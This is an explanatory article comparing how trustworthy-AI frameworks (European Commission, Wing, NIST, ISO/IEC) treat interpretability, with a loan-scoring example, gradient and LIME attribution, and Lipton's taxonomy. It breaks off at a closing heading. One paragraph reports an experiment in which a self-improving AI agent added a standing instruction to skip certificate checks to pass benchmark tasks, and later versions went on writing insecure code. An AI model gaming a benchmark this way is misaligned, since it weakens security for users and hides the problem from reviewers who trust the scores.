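# Interpretability in trustworthy AI research: how it relates to transparency, robustness and fairness

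## What trustworthy AI is and where interpretability appears on its lists

Trustworthy AI is the area of research and policy concerned with which properties justify relying on an AI system, and how to achieve and check them. Much of its output consists of lists of requirements that a system should meet, typically including safety, fairness and privacy. Government bodies, standards committees and groups of researchers write these lists, and others then work out how to test for the requirements. Most lists include interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a system works inside and why it gives its outputs, either as a separate requirement or as part of transparency. A few leave it out.

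Many authors prefer the word explainability, which refers to how well someone can give the reasons for a system's behaviour in terms the audience understands. Some, but not all, treat it as a synonym for interpretability. Either word is enough to identify interpretability on a list.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, and trustworthiness is whatever about the system would justify that attitude. A loan officer trusts scoring software when she acts on its scores without rechecking them. She may trust untrustworthy software because its screen looks professional, or refuse to rely on trustworthy software because a colleague once had trouble with it.

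The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way" in their draft *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). Under this definition, a system has to do what people expect of it, and somebody has to be able to check that it does. The definition is less clear about whose expectations count. A bank, its regulator and a loan applicant want different things from the same software, and if all of them expected very little, a poor system could pass. ISO/IEC partly concede the point in a note saying that the relevant characteristics depend on the sector, the product and the data.

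According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), managing the risks of AI makes systems more trustworthy, which in turn cultivates public trust. This order seems right, but the last step is a prediction about human psychology and isn't guaranteed by the concept of trustworthiness.

Interpretability does not fit neatly under either trust or trustworthiness. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) includes it on the stated assumption that people perceive risk when they cannot make sense of a system's output, which is a claim about perception. If an explanation reassures a loan officer without improving the system's scores, she trusts the system more even though it is no more trustworthy. ISO/IEC evidently recognize this danger, since their draft has an annex section on excessive persuasion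 by explanations.

### A bank's loan-scoring model

To illustrate all the requirements, suppose a bank wants to use AI to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default. This is an ordinary use of the technology. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, puts credit decisions first among the uses its examiners should evaluate.

The bank has records of 50,000 past loans. Each record shows whether the borrower repaid and lists several features, or measured properties, of the borrower, namely income, existing debt, missed payments in the past two years, years in the current job, and postcode. A model is a formula that turns these features into a prediction using adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a computer starts with arbitrary parameter values and compares the model's predictions for past borrowers with what those borrowers did.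 It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many times. The trained model is the formula with its final parameter values. The bank uses it to estimate a new applicant's probability of default from their features, and refuses anyone whose estimate is above 0.2.

If the formula adds points for missed payments and subtracts points for income, an employee can work through it by hand. Such a model is intrinsically interpretable, meaning that a person can read its structure directly. A neural network is much harder to follow. It arranges its arithmetic in layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own parameters, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. Even a modest network for loans may have thousands of weights, and the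 bank usually won't find one that means "refuse people with two missed payments", because whatever rule the network follows is spread over the whole calculation.

People call such a model a black box, and ISO/IEC distinguish two meanings of the phrase. A closed box gives access only to its outputs. An opaque box has no intrinsic interpretability, however much access one has. The model is a closed box to the loan applicant. The bank's engineers can print out every weight, but the model is still opaque to them because, according to the draft, a decision process represented by millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. Publishing the weights would therefore give outsiders access to the model without making it interpretable.

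In *Trustworthy AI*, the Columbia University computer scientist Jeannette Wing (2020) says the difficulty arises because a machine generates the model, so nobody had to make it readable. In a comparison she admits is crude, she likens a deep neural network to a mass of if-then-else statements that a human programmer would be unlikely to write.

The other requirements that matter most here are robustness, fairness and transparency. For the bank, robustness means that the model keeps scoring applicants accurately when a recession changes who applies, or when a fraudster adjusts a form to get past it. Fairness means that harmful bias and discrimination do not affect who gets a loan. Transparency means that the bank gives applicants, staff and regulators the relevant information about the model, including the fact that it uses one.

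### From four pillars to seven requirements

The practice of listing such properties is older than the current interest in AI and comes from computer security. Wing starts its history with *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report from the US National Academies, and a series of research programmes that the National Science Foundation began in 2001. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", which referred to an internal white paper whose four pillars were security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. Microsoft was already promising its customers trustworthiness in the sense above, since the first three pillars were meant to give them good reason to trust its products.

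Over the next two decades, by Wing's account, the word came to stand for six overlapping properties of computing systems: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. Interpretability is not among them, plausibly because conventional software did not seem to need it. Programmers wrote the code, and Wing observes that one can mostly describe its behaviour in discrete logic. Large programs were hard to understand, but other people could read their code.

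Learned models came without such a text, and lists for AI began to mention explanation. The best-known early one is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). A High-Level Expert Group on AI presented it on 8 April 2019, after an open consultation on a draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. It set out four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and seven requirements for putting them into practice:

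- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Explicability, the principle closest to interpretability, is one of the document's four most basic commitments but is not listed as a separate practical requirement. The duty to explain decisions is part of the transparency requirement, along with traceability and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. After a trial period that ended in December 2019, the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist, which it presented in July 2020 for developers and deployers who wish to apply them.

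Wing, a computer scientist, worried that AI systems had become good enough to deploy while remaining brittle and unfair. Graffiti on a stop sign could make an image classifier misread it. A little noise added to a picture of a harmless skin lesion could change the diagnosis to cancer. She kept the six older properties and added seven: accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability/explainability, and ethical collection and use of data. She left the list open for "others, yet to be identified". In her scheme, transparency is whether an outside observer can tell how the system produced its outcome. Interpretability is whether somebody can justify the outcome with an explanation that a human understands or that means something to the end user. She says that the properties overlap, as transparency and interpretability clearly do.

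Wing devotes most of her paper to a proposal for checking the list by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a property instead of testing it case by case. Traditional verification shows that a program M satisfies a property P, written M ⊨ P. For a learned model, Wing includes the data D explicitly, writing D, M ⊨ P. At the bank, M would be the scoring model, and D would describe the applicants the bank expects. P might be that a change of a few euros in stated income never moves the estimate by more than 0.01. A proof would then cover every such applicant, including those who have not applied yet.

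D is difficult to specify. The property needs to hold only for realistic populations, so someone has to decide which populations are realistic. Wing admits that this looks circular, since the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model. One of her proposed solutions is to check the specification with independent statistical tools. Another is to start with a specification small enough for a person to inspect by hand, then refine it. The second approach also requires readability, but only of the specification, and the model remains as opaque as before.

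Interpretability fits this programme badly. Wing's examples of P for a learned model are safety, robustness, privacy and fairness, and she warns that some properties, including transparency and ethics, may never have a formal definition. She does not put interpretability in either group, but she describes it in terms of a human understanding something, which seems hard to express as P without a mathematical model of the human. Interpretability therefore seems to be among the requirements on her list that are hardest to prove a system meets.

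Two surveys of the growing literature then listed explainability as a separate entry. *Trustworthy AI: A Computational Perspective* (2021), by Haochen Liu and colleagues, organised the field into six dimensions: safety and robustness, non-discrimination and fairness, explainability, privacy, accountability and auditability, and environmental well-being. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence: A Review* (2022), by Davinder Kaur and colleagues, used fairness, explainability, accountability, reliability and acceptance. Acceptance is an odd entry because it describes what users do when they trust a system, while the other entries are meant to justify that trust.

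### NIST's framework and its revision

NIST released version 1.0 of its voluntary framework on 26 January 2023, after workshops and two public drafts, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; protective of privacy; fair, with harmful bias managed; and "explainable and interpretable".

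Of the seven characteristics, NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition and the base for the rest. It draws accountability and transparency as a vertical box alongside the others because they relate to all of them. Explainability and interpretability have no special position. NIST also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which would make a loan model that nobody can interpret untrustworthy, however well it did on the other characteristics. But it adds that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting, and it leaves the metrics and thresholds to human judgement. The framework could therefore be cited both for and against a bank's use of an opaque model.

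NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term also used for ordinary AI systems. NIST's general topic page on its work in this area, *Super intelligence* (2017), now has the same name, and the OCC uses the phrase for software that makes credit decisions and detects fraud.

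It is not yet clear whether the new draft changes the list of characteristics. NIST's summary describes the draft as the successor to version 1.0 and does not mention the seven characteristics. None of the subjects named in the 2025 instruction is the title of a characteristic. The passage on fairness was the most likely to change, because it refers to equality and equity. The passage on explainability and interpretability covers none of the named subjects, so the instruction gives no reason to move or delete that entry. The 2023 list remains NIST's current one until it adopts a final text.

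### Eight lists compared

The most recent list in the comparison comes from *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems revise their own prompts, memories or parameters and also the mechanisms that produce later revisions. The survey sorts the requirements into four themes and places understanding under "transparency and controllability". A reviewer has to understand what the system changed and why the change passed its checks, whereas the applicant at the bank wants to understand a decision.

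An experiment by Roesner and Kohno, described in the survey, shows why this matters. A benchmark included tasks with self-signed certificates, which a program cannot verify in the normal way. The AI agent making improvements responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which are a basic protection when connecting to websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A reviewer who looked only at benchmark scores could easily have missed the problem.

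| List | Entries | Place of interpretability | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | 4 pillars | Absent | Security, privacy, reliability, business integrity |
| European Commission, 2019 | 7 requirements | Under another heading | Explaining decisions is part of transparency |
| Wing, 2020 | 13 properties, list left open | Stands alone | "Interpretability/Explainability" is one entry, separate from transparency |
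| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | 6 dimensions | Stands alone | Under the name explainability |
| Kaur and colleagues, 2022 | 5 requirements | Stands alone | Under the name explainability |
| NIST, 2023 | 7 characteristics | Shares an entry | "Explainable and interpretable"; transparency is with accountability |
| ISO/IEC, 2025 draft | 12 examples | Absent | Transparency is on the list; fairness and robustness are also missing |
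| Pu and colleagues, 2026 | 4 themes | Under another heading | Part of "transparency and controllability" |

Some of the variation is probably due to length. An author with four headings has to merge things that an author with thirteen can keep separate, so not every merger reflects a theory of interpretability. Length does not explain the omission from the ISO/IEC list, which has twelve entries, including authenticity and usability, and appears in a document devoted to explainability. The list is explicitly a set of examples, so the omission is not a rejection.

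The introduction to the same draft suggests a better explanation, where ISO/IEC describe the overarching goal of explainability as evaluating the trustworthiness of AI systems. On this view, explainability is an instrument for checking the requirements and need not be a requirement itself, much as an audit is a way to check whether a company's accounts are honest. If interpretability is part of trustworthiness, the bank's neural network is deficient when nobody can interpret it, even if it passes every test of accuracy, robustness and fairness. If interpretability is an instrument, the bank may use other instruments, and the network is acceptable when those are good enough. It is mostly unclear from the lists which view their authors hold, and much of the disagreement over the value of interpretability stems from the difference between the two views.

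### How feature attribution works

A bank that has already trained a neural network can still try to explain its outputs with a separate analysis, which produces a post-hoc explanation. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a particular output. Attribution methods include the gradient, which requires access to the inside of the model, and LIME, which requires only the model's outputs.

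A toy formula can stand in for the network. Let *a* be an applicant's income, *d* the existing debt and *m* the missed payments, each measured in standard deviations above or below the average applicant. The model first calculates

z = −1.5 − 0.5a + 0.8d + d·m

and then converts z into a probability of default, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The last term of z means that missed payments matter more for people with large debts. Take an applicant with a = −0.4, d = 1 and m = 0.5. For her z is 0 and p is 0.5, far above the bank's limit of 0.2, so the bank refuses the loan.

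The gradient measures how fast p changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. In a real network, the computer finds it by backpropagation, which is also used in training. Training uses backpropagation to calculate how the error responds to each weight, while attribution keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the output responds to each input. In the toy model, calculus gives the gradient directly. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), here 0.25, and multiplying it by the slope of z for each feature gives −0.125 for income, 0.325 for debt and 0.25 for missed payments. Debt has the largest score. Raising her debt by a tenth of a unit would raise the estimated risk by about three percentage points, and a higher income would lower it.

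Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman used the same calculation on image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). The inputs are pixels, and the scores form a picture showing which pixels the classification is most sensitive to.

The scores hold only for this applicant. For someone with average debt, d = 0, the gradient for missed payments is exactly zero, because the last term of z vanishes. For an applicant with average income, d = 3 and m = 1.7, the estimated risk is 0.998, where the curve is almost flat and the gradient for every feature is below 0.01. A naive reader would conclude that neither debt nor missed payments had much to do with the refusal, when together they account for nearly all of it. The gradient measures sensitivity to small changes rather than contribution, and several later methods exist mainly to address this difference.

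LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) comes from Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It fits a simple model around one prediction and offers the simple model as the explanation. For the refused applicant the steps are these:

1. Generate several thousand fictitious applicants by randomly varying her income, debt and missed payments.
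2. Run each of them through the bank's model and record the estimated risk.
3. Give each a weight according to similarity, so that near-copies of the real applicant count heavily and very different people hardly count. A common choice is e^(−distance²/width²), where the analyst sets the width.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded risks. The fitting procedure minimises the weighted squared difference between the simple model's estimates and the bank's, plus a penalty for using many features.
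5. Read off the coefficients of the simple model as the attribution scores.

Since the method uses only inputs and outputs, an outside auditor could apply it without seeing inside the model, provided the bank allowed enough queries. For a smooth model like the toy one, and with no penalty, the coefficients approach the gradient as the width shrinks. With a larger width, they describe a broader neighbourhood. This can help where the curve is flat, but it also mixes in applicants with average debt, for whom missed payments make no difference. The scores therefore change with the width, and no fact about the refused applicant determines which width is correct.

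Varying features independently can produce fictitious applicants unlike almost any real person, such as someone with a very high income and no job, and the bank's model may behave strangely on them because its training data included no such cases. The straight-line fit can also be poor. Researchers use the word faithfulness for how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Faithfulness is always a concern with LIME because the coefficients the loan officer reads belong to a second model, not to the neural network that refused the loan.

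## What "interpretability" means, and why official definitions disagree

Suppose the bank keeps its neural network and uses LIME to give the loan officer a list of scores for every refused applicant. Whether the network is now interpretable depends on the definition. If interpretability means understanding how the system works inside, the network is as opaque as before, because the scores describe a second, simpler model. If it means giving people reasons they can follow, the bank has probably achieved it. Researchers use the word in both ways, often without saying which, and the official vocabularies adopted by NIST and ISO/IEC don't match.

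### The common definitions

The more demanding definition of interpretability is an understanding of the model's inner workings. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses almost these words, but to define transparency. Under this definition, someone must know not only which features mattered most but also what the model does with them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give a more popular definition in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...", adapting a dictionary entry for "interpret". They admit that explanation still lacks a formal definition, and complain that researchers evaluate interpretability largely on the basis of "you'll know it when you see it".

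Taken literally, their definition doesn't require an explanation to be true of the model, so a clear but false account would satisfy it. They almost certainly didn't intend this, since they value interpretability as a way to check whether a system is safe or fair, and a false account is useless for that.

Surveys of trustworthy AI tend to focus on how the model makes its decision. *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices* (2021) defines explainability in these terms and reserves "transparency" for disclosing information about the system's whole life cycle. Liu and colleagues quote Doshi-Velez and Kim's sentence too, but as a definition of explainability. They also quote the computer scientist Tim Miller's definition, "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision".

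Borrowing of this kind leads to mistakes. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) also presented Doshi-Velez and Kim's sentence as a definition of explainability, and credited another researcher, Zachary Lipton, with a taxonomy that has explainability at the top. Footnotes added after publication corrected both points, stating that Doshi-Velez and Kim were defining interpretability and that interpretability is also Lipton's top-level term. Other papers confuse the two terms too. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by specialists, papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature very difficult to follow "(even for us)".

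### Lipton's taxonomy

The taxonomy that Kieser and colleagues misread comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton noticed that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the word. His reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined, rather than that everybody agreed on an unwritten definition. He divided the ideas in use into transparency, which means understanding how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which covers what else one can learn from it. In trustworthy AI, transparency usually means disclosure instead. Lipton distinguishes three notions of transparency: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

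A model is simulatable if a person can use its inputs and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Suppose the bank used a decision tree, in which the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about each application lead to a prediction. A tree with three levels has at most seven questions and eight endings, and would fit on an index card. A tree with twenty levels can have more than a million questions, although at most twenty apply to any one applicant. An employee could check a single refusal in a few minutes and still have little idea how the tree treats other applicants. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for one prediction.

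What counts as reasonable time is subjective, but Lipton thinks human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity can span only a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable. A deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a later comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

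Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A linear model of loan default, for example, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so the weight on missed payments can be read as the strength of their association with default. The inputs must also be understandable, which rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features.

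Lipton warns against accepting such readings blindly. The association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Adding the applicant's age to the bank's model could likewise change the sign of the weight on years in the current job.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training algorithm. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

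Later papers often use this last term with a different meaning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* applies it to how a trained model produces its output. Its example is a model that finds the most similar past case and predicts the same result, which anyone can follow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* applies it to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be fully examined. A neural network is arguably transparent in the newer sense, because the bank's engineers can check all of its arithmetic, but it isn't in Lipton's.

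*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) also nests the three notions, so that every simulatable model counts as decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. If the bank renamed the inputs of its three-level tree V1, V2 and V3, an employee could still work out every prediction by hand but could not explain any question in the tree.

Lipton's category of post-hoc explanation includes verbal explanations, visualisations, local methods such as the gradient and LIME, and explanation by example. To explain by example, the bank could show the officer the past borrowers whom the network represents as most similar to the applicant. Lipton observes that people are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense. Nobody can read a loan officer's reasons from her neurons. She can state them, but the process that produces her statement may differ from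 the one that produced her decision.

### Designing a readable model or explaining an opaque one

*Interpretable Machine Learning* treats designing an interpretable model and explaining a black box as basically different activities, and criticizes review papers for all failing to distinguish them. At least two surveys from later that year do distinguish them. *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices* separates explainability by design from post-hoc explainability. Liu and colleagues report a usage in which "interpretable" describes models that people can understand directly, and "explainable" describes models that stay opaque and need additional techniques to explain them.

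The bank can get intrinsic interpretability by restricting the form of the model before training, for instance to trees with three levels. The trained model is then its own explanation. Whether this restriction reduces accuracy is disputed. A post-hoc explanation doesn't require the restriction. Intrinsic interpretability is a property of a model and a post-hoc explanation is the product of a method, so a model can have both. According to the 2025 ISO/IEC draft, post-hoc explanations are often used with opaque models but are not limited to them. For example, the bank could run LIME on its three-level tree, although it would have little reason to.

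The distinction matters because, as Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, infinitely many explanations can account for a given decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. They call an explanation introspective if its information comes from that process and keeps its symbolic meaning, and a post-hoc rationalisation if it is generated by observing the system from outside. Printing all of a network's weights is technically introspective, but they dismiss it as neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful for any but trivial problems.

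Sheh and Monteath think rationalisation is sometimes acceptable. If a service robot does something surprising, a plausible explanation that the user accepts may be better than a true one that she can't follow. But they want an explanation of the real process when the purpose is to correct faults or hold somebody accountable. They also note that the end user may be unable to tell which kind of explanation she has received. At the bank, for example, the loan officer could see the same sentence on a screen in either case.

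### NIST's "what", "how" and "why"

NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of the purpose it was designed for. In NIST's account, transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability can show why it made the decision and what that means to the user.

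In the toy example above, the answer to "what happened" is that the model estimated the applicant's probability of default at 0.5 and the bank refused her the loan. The answer to "how" is that the model took a weighted sum of her income, her debt and the product of her debt and missed payments, then converted it into a probability. The answer to "why" is that the estimate means she is as likely to default as to repay, and the bank does not lend to anyone whose estimate is above 0.2.

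The distinction goes back to a NIST report by Broniatowski (2021), *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on experimental research into how people comprehend information, especially numbers. Broniatowski defines interpreting an output as relating it to the system's purpose and to its users' goals, values and preferences, and explaining it as accurately describing the mechanism that led to it. Broniatowski expects explainability to be more useful to developers and data scientists, and interpretability to matter to users and regulators. This seems right for loan applicants, most of whom would learn little from even an accurate description of the bank's formula.

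Many researchers use the words the other way round. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that machine learning researchers tend to say "interpretability" when they study how an algorithm makes its decisions. The paper's own definitions can be summarised as E = I(L(R × F, T)), where L is the learning algorithm, fitted to records R with features F and a target T. The interpretation I represents L's logic, and the explanation E is what the user comes to understand through I. These meanings are nearly the reverse of NIST's. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal components of neural networks, would also come under explainability in NIST's terms.

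A bank that promised its regulator an "interpretable" model could satisfy NIST's definition by keeping its neural network and clearly explaining what the scores mean. But a regulator who had read Lipton might expect a model simple enough to work through by hand.

NIST's distinction between how and why is also unclear. NIST suggests that risks to interpretability can often be addressed by describing why the system made a particular prediction. In the toy example, a natural answer is that the applicant's debt and missed payments raised the estimate. But that answer describes part of the mechanism, and NIST assigns descriptions of the mechanism to explainability.

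*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) sorts the questions differently. It groups "what" with "why" and "why not" with "what if", and uses "how" for the question of how to modify a system to get a better outcome. For the refused applicant, a what-if answer is that her debt would have to fall by slightly more than one standard deviation, to about average, to bring the estimate down to 0.2. According to *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices*, rejected applicants also want to know what they could do to qualify. None of NIST's three questions obviously covers this.

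*Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) says that people often conflate the two properties, and proposes psychometric evaluations of them. If people's scores on the two varied independently, that would strengthen the case for NIST's distinction, but it would not show which word should go with which property.

### Explainability as an umbrella term

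ISO and IEC took a different approach in Technical Specification 6254, the finished version of the draft discussed above. In the introduction, ISO/IEC (2025) concede that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency" and that people discuss the same methods under the names explainability, interpretability and sometimes transparency. They use explainability as the umbrella term because the document is meant to help organisations comply with regulatory requirements, whichever term the regulator used.

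Under the specification, an AI system is explainable if "a given human audience" can understand the reasons for what it does. A note adds that explainability methods can let people form interpretations as well as produce explanations. The related definitions below are from the March 2025 draft, and the final wording may differ.

The draft defines an explanation as the result of expressing reasons in a way humans can understand, and an interpretation as the result of a human understanding them. An interpretation can follow from an explanation or from direct observation. For example, an engineer who looks at the three-level tree and sees why it refused somebody has an interpretation without having been given an explanation.

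The draft also separates two kinds of reason. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is information sufficient to choose the decision, whether or not it affected the system. Suppose the bank's network refuses an applicant because of her postcode, and an employee then points out that she has large debts and several missed payments. If those facts are enough to refuse a loan, the employee has given a justification, but the rationale is still her postcode.

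Under the draft, the reasons that make a system explainable can be of either kind, so a system could count as explainable even if nobody knew what had caused its decisions. This fits badly with the draft's objective of ensuring that a decision "was taken for the right reasons", which only a rationale can show. Rosenfeld and Richardson are more explicit about the danger, saying that a justification need not be faithful and that one can produce it even for a system that is not interpretable.

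The draft uses the term "behavioural accuracy" for how closely the outcomes an explanation predicts match the system's actual decisions. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. If a town's poorest postcodes also have the most indebted residents, an explanation based on debt might predict nearly all of the network's refusals and still be wrong about their cause.

The draft has "interpretability" in its title but does not define the word on its own. It defines intrinsic interpretability, which means that a model holds its decision process in a form people can understand. This is closer to NIST's explainability than to NIST's interpretability. The European Commission's expert group differs from both by treating the explanation of decisions as part of transparency. Its definition of technical explainability, as quoted in *POLARIS* (2024), a framework for developing trustworthy AI, requires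 that people can understand and trace a system's decisions. Because decisions must be traceable, a justification alone would probably not be enough.

The official texts disagree partly because they serve different purposes. NIST adopted a distinction from psychology, where the user's comprehension is the main concern. ISO/IEC wanted a document that works with regulations written in several vocabularies. Neither had much reason to follow machine learning researchers, who disagreed among themselves.

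### Four test cases

Applying the definitions to four systems shows how much they differ. The first is the three-level decision tree, with questions about missed payments, debt and income. The second is a linear model with 10,000 inputs, each the applicant's spending in one category of transaction. The third is the neural network with LIME. The fourth is a language model, a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The bank gives it the application and asks for a decision, then for its reasons.

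The verdicts in the table are judgements based on the wording of each definition, and most do not come from the people who wrote the definitions.

| Definition | Three-level tree | Linear model, 10,000 inputs | Neural network with LIME | Language model's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of inner workings | Yes | Piece by piece | No | No |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim: understandable terms | Yes | Yes, in summary | Yes | Yes |
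| Lipton: simulatability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lipton: decomposability | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lipton: algorithmic transparency | Depends on the training method | Yes | No | No |
| Lipton: post-hoc explanation | Possible but unnecessary | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| Surveys: how the model makes its decision | Yes | Yes, with effort | Approximately | Not established |
| Commission's expert group: understood and traced | Yes | Traced, hardly understood | No | No |
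| NIST: explainability | Yes | Yes, for engineers | Approximately | Not established |
| NIST: interpretability | Only with added context | Only with added context | Only with added context | Yes, if it gives the context correctly |
| ISO/IEC: explainability | Yes | Depends on the audience | Yes, for trained staff | Yes, if a justification is enough |
| ISO/IEC draft: intrinsic interpretability | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |

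The tree does well on almost every definition, but it does not meet NIST's by itself, because it only gives an estimated risk and somebody still has to tell the applicant what that means for her. Its algorithmic transparency depends on how the bank trained it. Common methods choose one question at a time and don't guarantee that the whole tree is the best available. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also tests GOSDT, a method that produces provably minimal trees.

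The linear model shows the differences between Lipton's notions most clearly. At ten seconds per input, working through one prediction by hand would take about 28 hours, too long for the model to count as simulatable. Yet every weight has a plain meaning, and the mathematics of the model's training is well understood. A summary of the twenty largest weights would be easier to read, but it would omit 9,980 inputs whose combined effect might determine the prediction.

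A language model's account of its own answer is the hardest case, because the account is more text from the same network, and nothing in the way the network generates text forces it to match the calculation behind the answer. Lipton described an earlier, similar problem in work by Krening and colleagues, who had one model choose actions and trained another to put the strategy into words. The second model learned from explanations by human players, so its output might be plausible without being faithful. Sheh and Monteath raise a similar doubt about networks that learn to explain themselves, since there is no guarantee that the explanation results from the same operation as the decision. A language model's account may still be correct in a particular case, but it would satisfy Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording even if it were not.

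### What is understood, by whom and how well

Much of the disagreement in the table arises because the definitions leave different questions open. One is what people are supposed to understand, which could be the meaning of an output, the reasons for a single decision, the whole model, one of its parts, or the training that produced it. Doshi-Velez and Kim call knowledge of general patterns global interpretability and knowledge of the reasons for one decision local interpretability. Somebody who wants to detect bias may need to know the general patterns, while a rejected applicant needs the reasons for their own rejection.

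Sheh and Monteath add that knowing which attributes a system used is different from knowing how it used them. LIME's scores mostly show the officer which features mattered near one applicant, while a tree also shows the thresholds. Neither shows her how the model came to be that way. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) notes that interpretability might also include understanding how an algorithm found correlations in its data, and that many supposedly interpretable algorithms don't provide this understanding.

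Definitions also differ in whether they specify who has to understand the model. ISO/IEC mention a given audience, but Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition refers only to "a human", even though they later list the user's expertise and available time among the factors that probably matter. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) likewise points out that how simple a model must be to count as simulatable depends on its user. In Rosenfeld and Richardson's terms, two people can receive the same interpretation I and end up with different explanations E. An engineer with a week to spare may understand the linear model when an applicant with five minutes cannot, so it makes little sense to call a model interpretable without saying to whom.

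The question that definitions neglect most is how well people understand. An explanation can be easy to follow but wrong, or accurate but impossible to follow. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) addresses this by dividing explainability into interpretability and fidelity, its word for faithfulness. An explanation is interpretable if it is clear (it gives a single rationale that is similar for similar cases) and parsimonious (compact). It is faithful if it is complete (one could compute the output from it) and sound (true to the model). A system counts as explainable if its model is intrinsically interpretable or comes with an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful.

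This definition handles the last two test cases better than Doshi-Velez and Kim's. LIME's short list of scores is parsimonious, but it is incomplete and, at best, sound only for cases close to the applicant being explained. The language model's account may be clear, but the bank has to establish its fidelity before calling the system explainable. However, the definition adds another, narrow meaning of "interpretability", under which a false explanation can be fully interpretable.

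Researchers can measure some aspects of interpretability by testing people. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose forward simulation, in which participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output and say what would change it. These tests use simplified tasks. Testing people on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, takes more resources. The option that takes the fewest resources uses no people and relies on a proxy, such as the number of features in a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this option most appropriate when earlier human experiments have validated the proxy.

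Such tests have no standard protocol. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that an earlier study measured simulatability as the gap between a person's estimate of a linear model's output and the actual output. Its own survey instead counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. To measure decomposability, the survey asked how the formula behaved when one variable changed within a given range. A model could do well on one measure and badly on another, so two papers reporting "simulatability" may not have measured the same thing.

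### Could one definition serve all uses?

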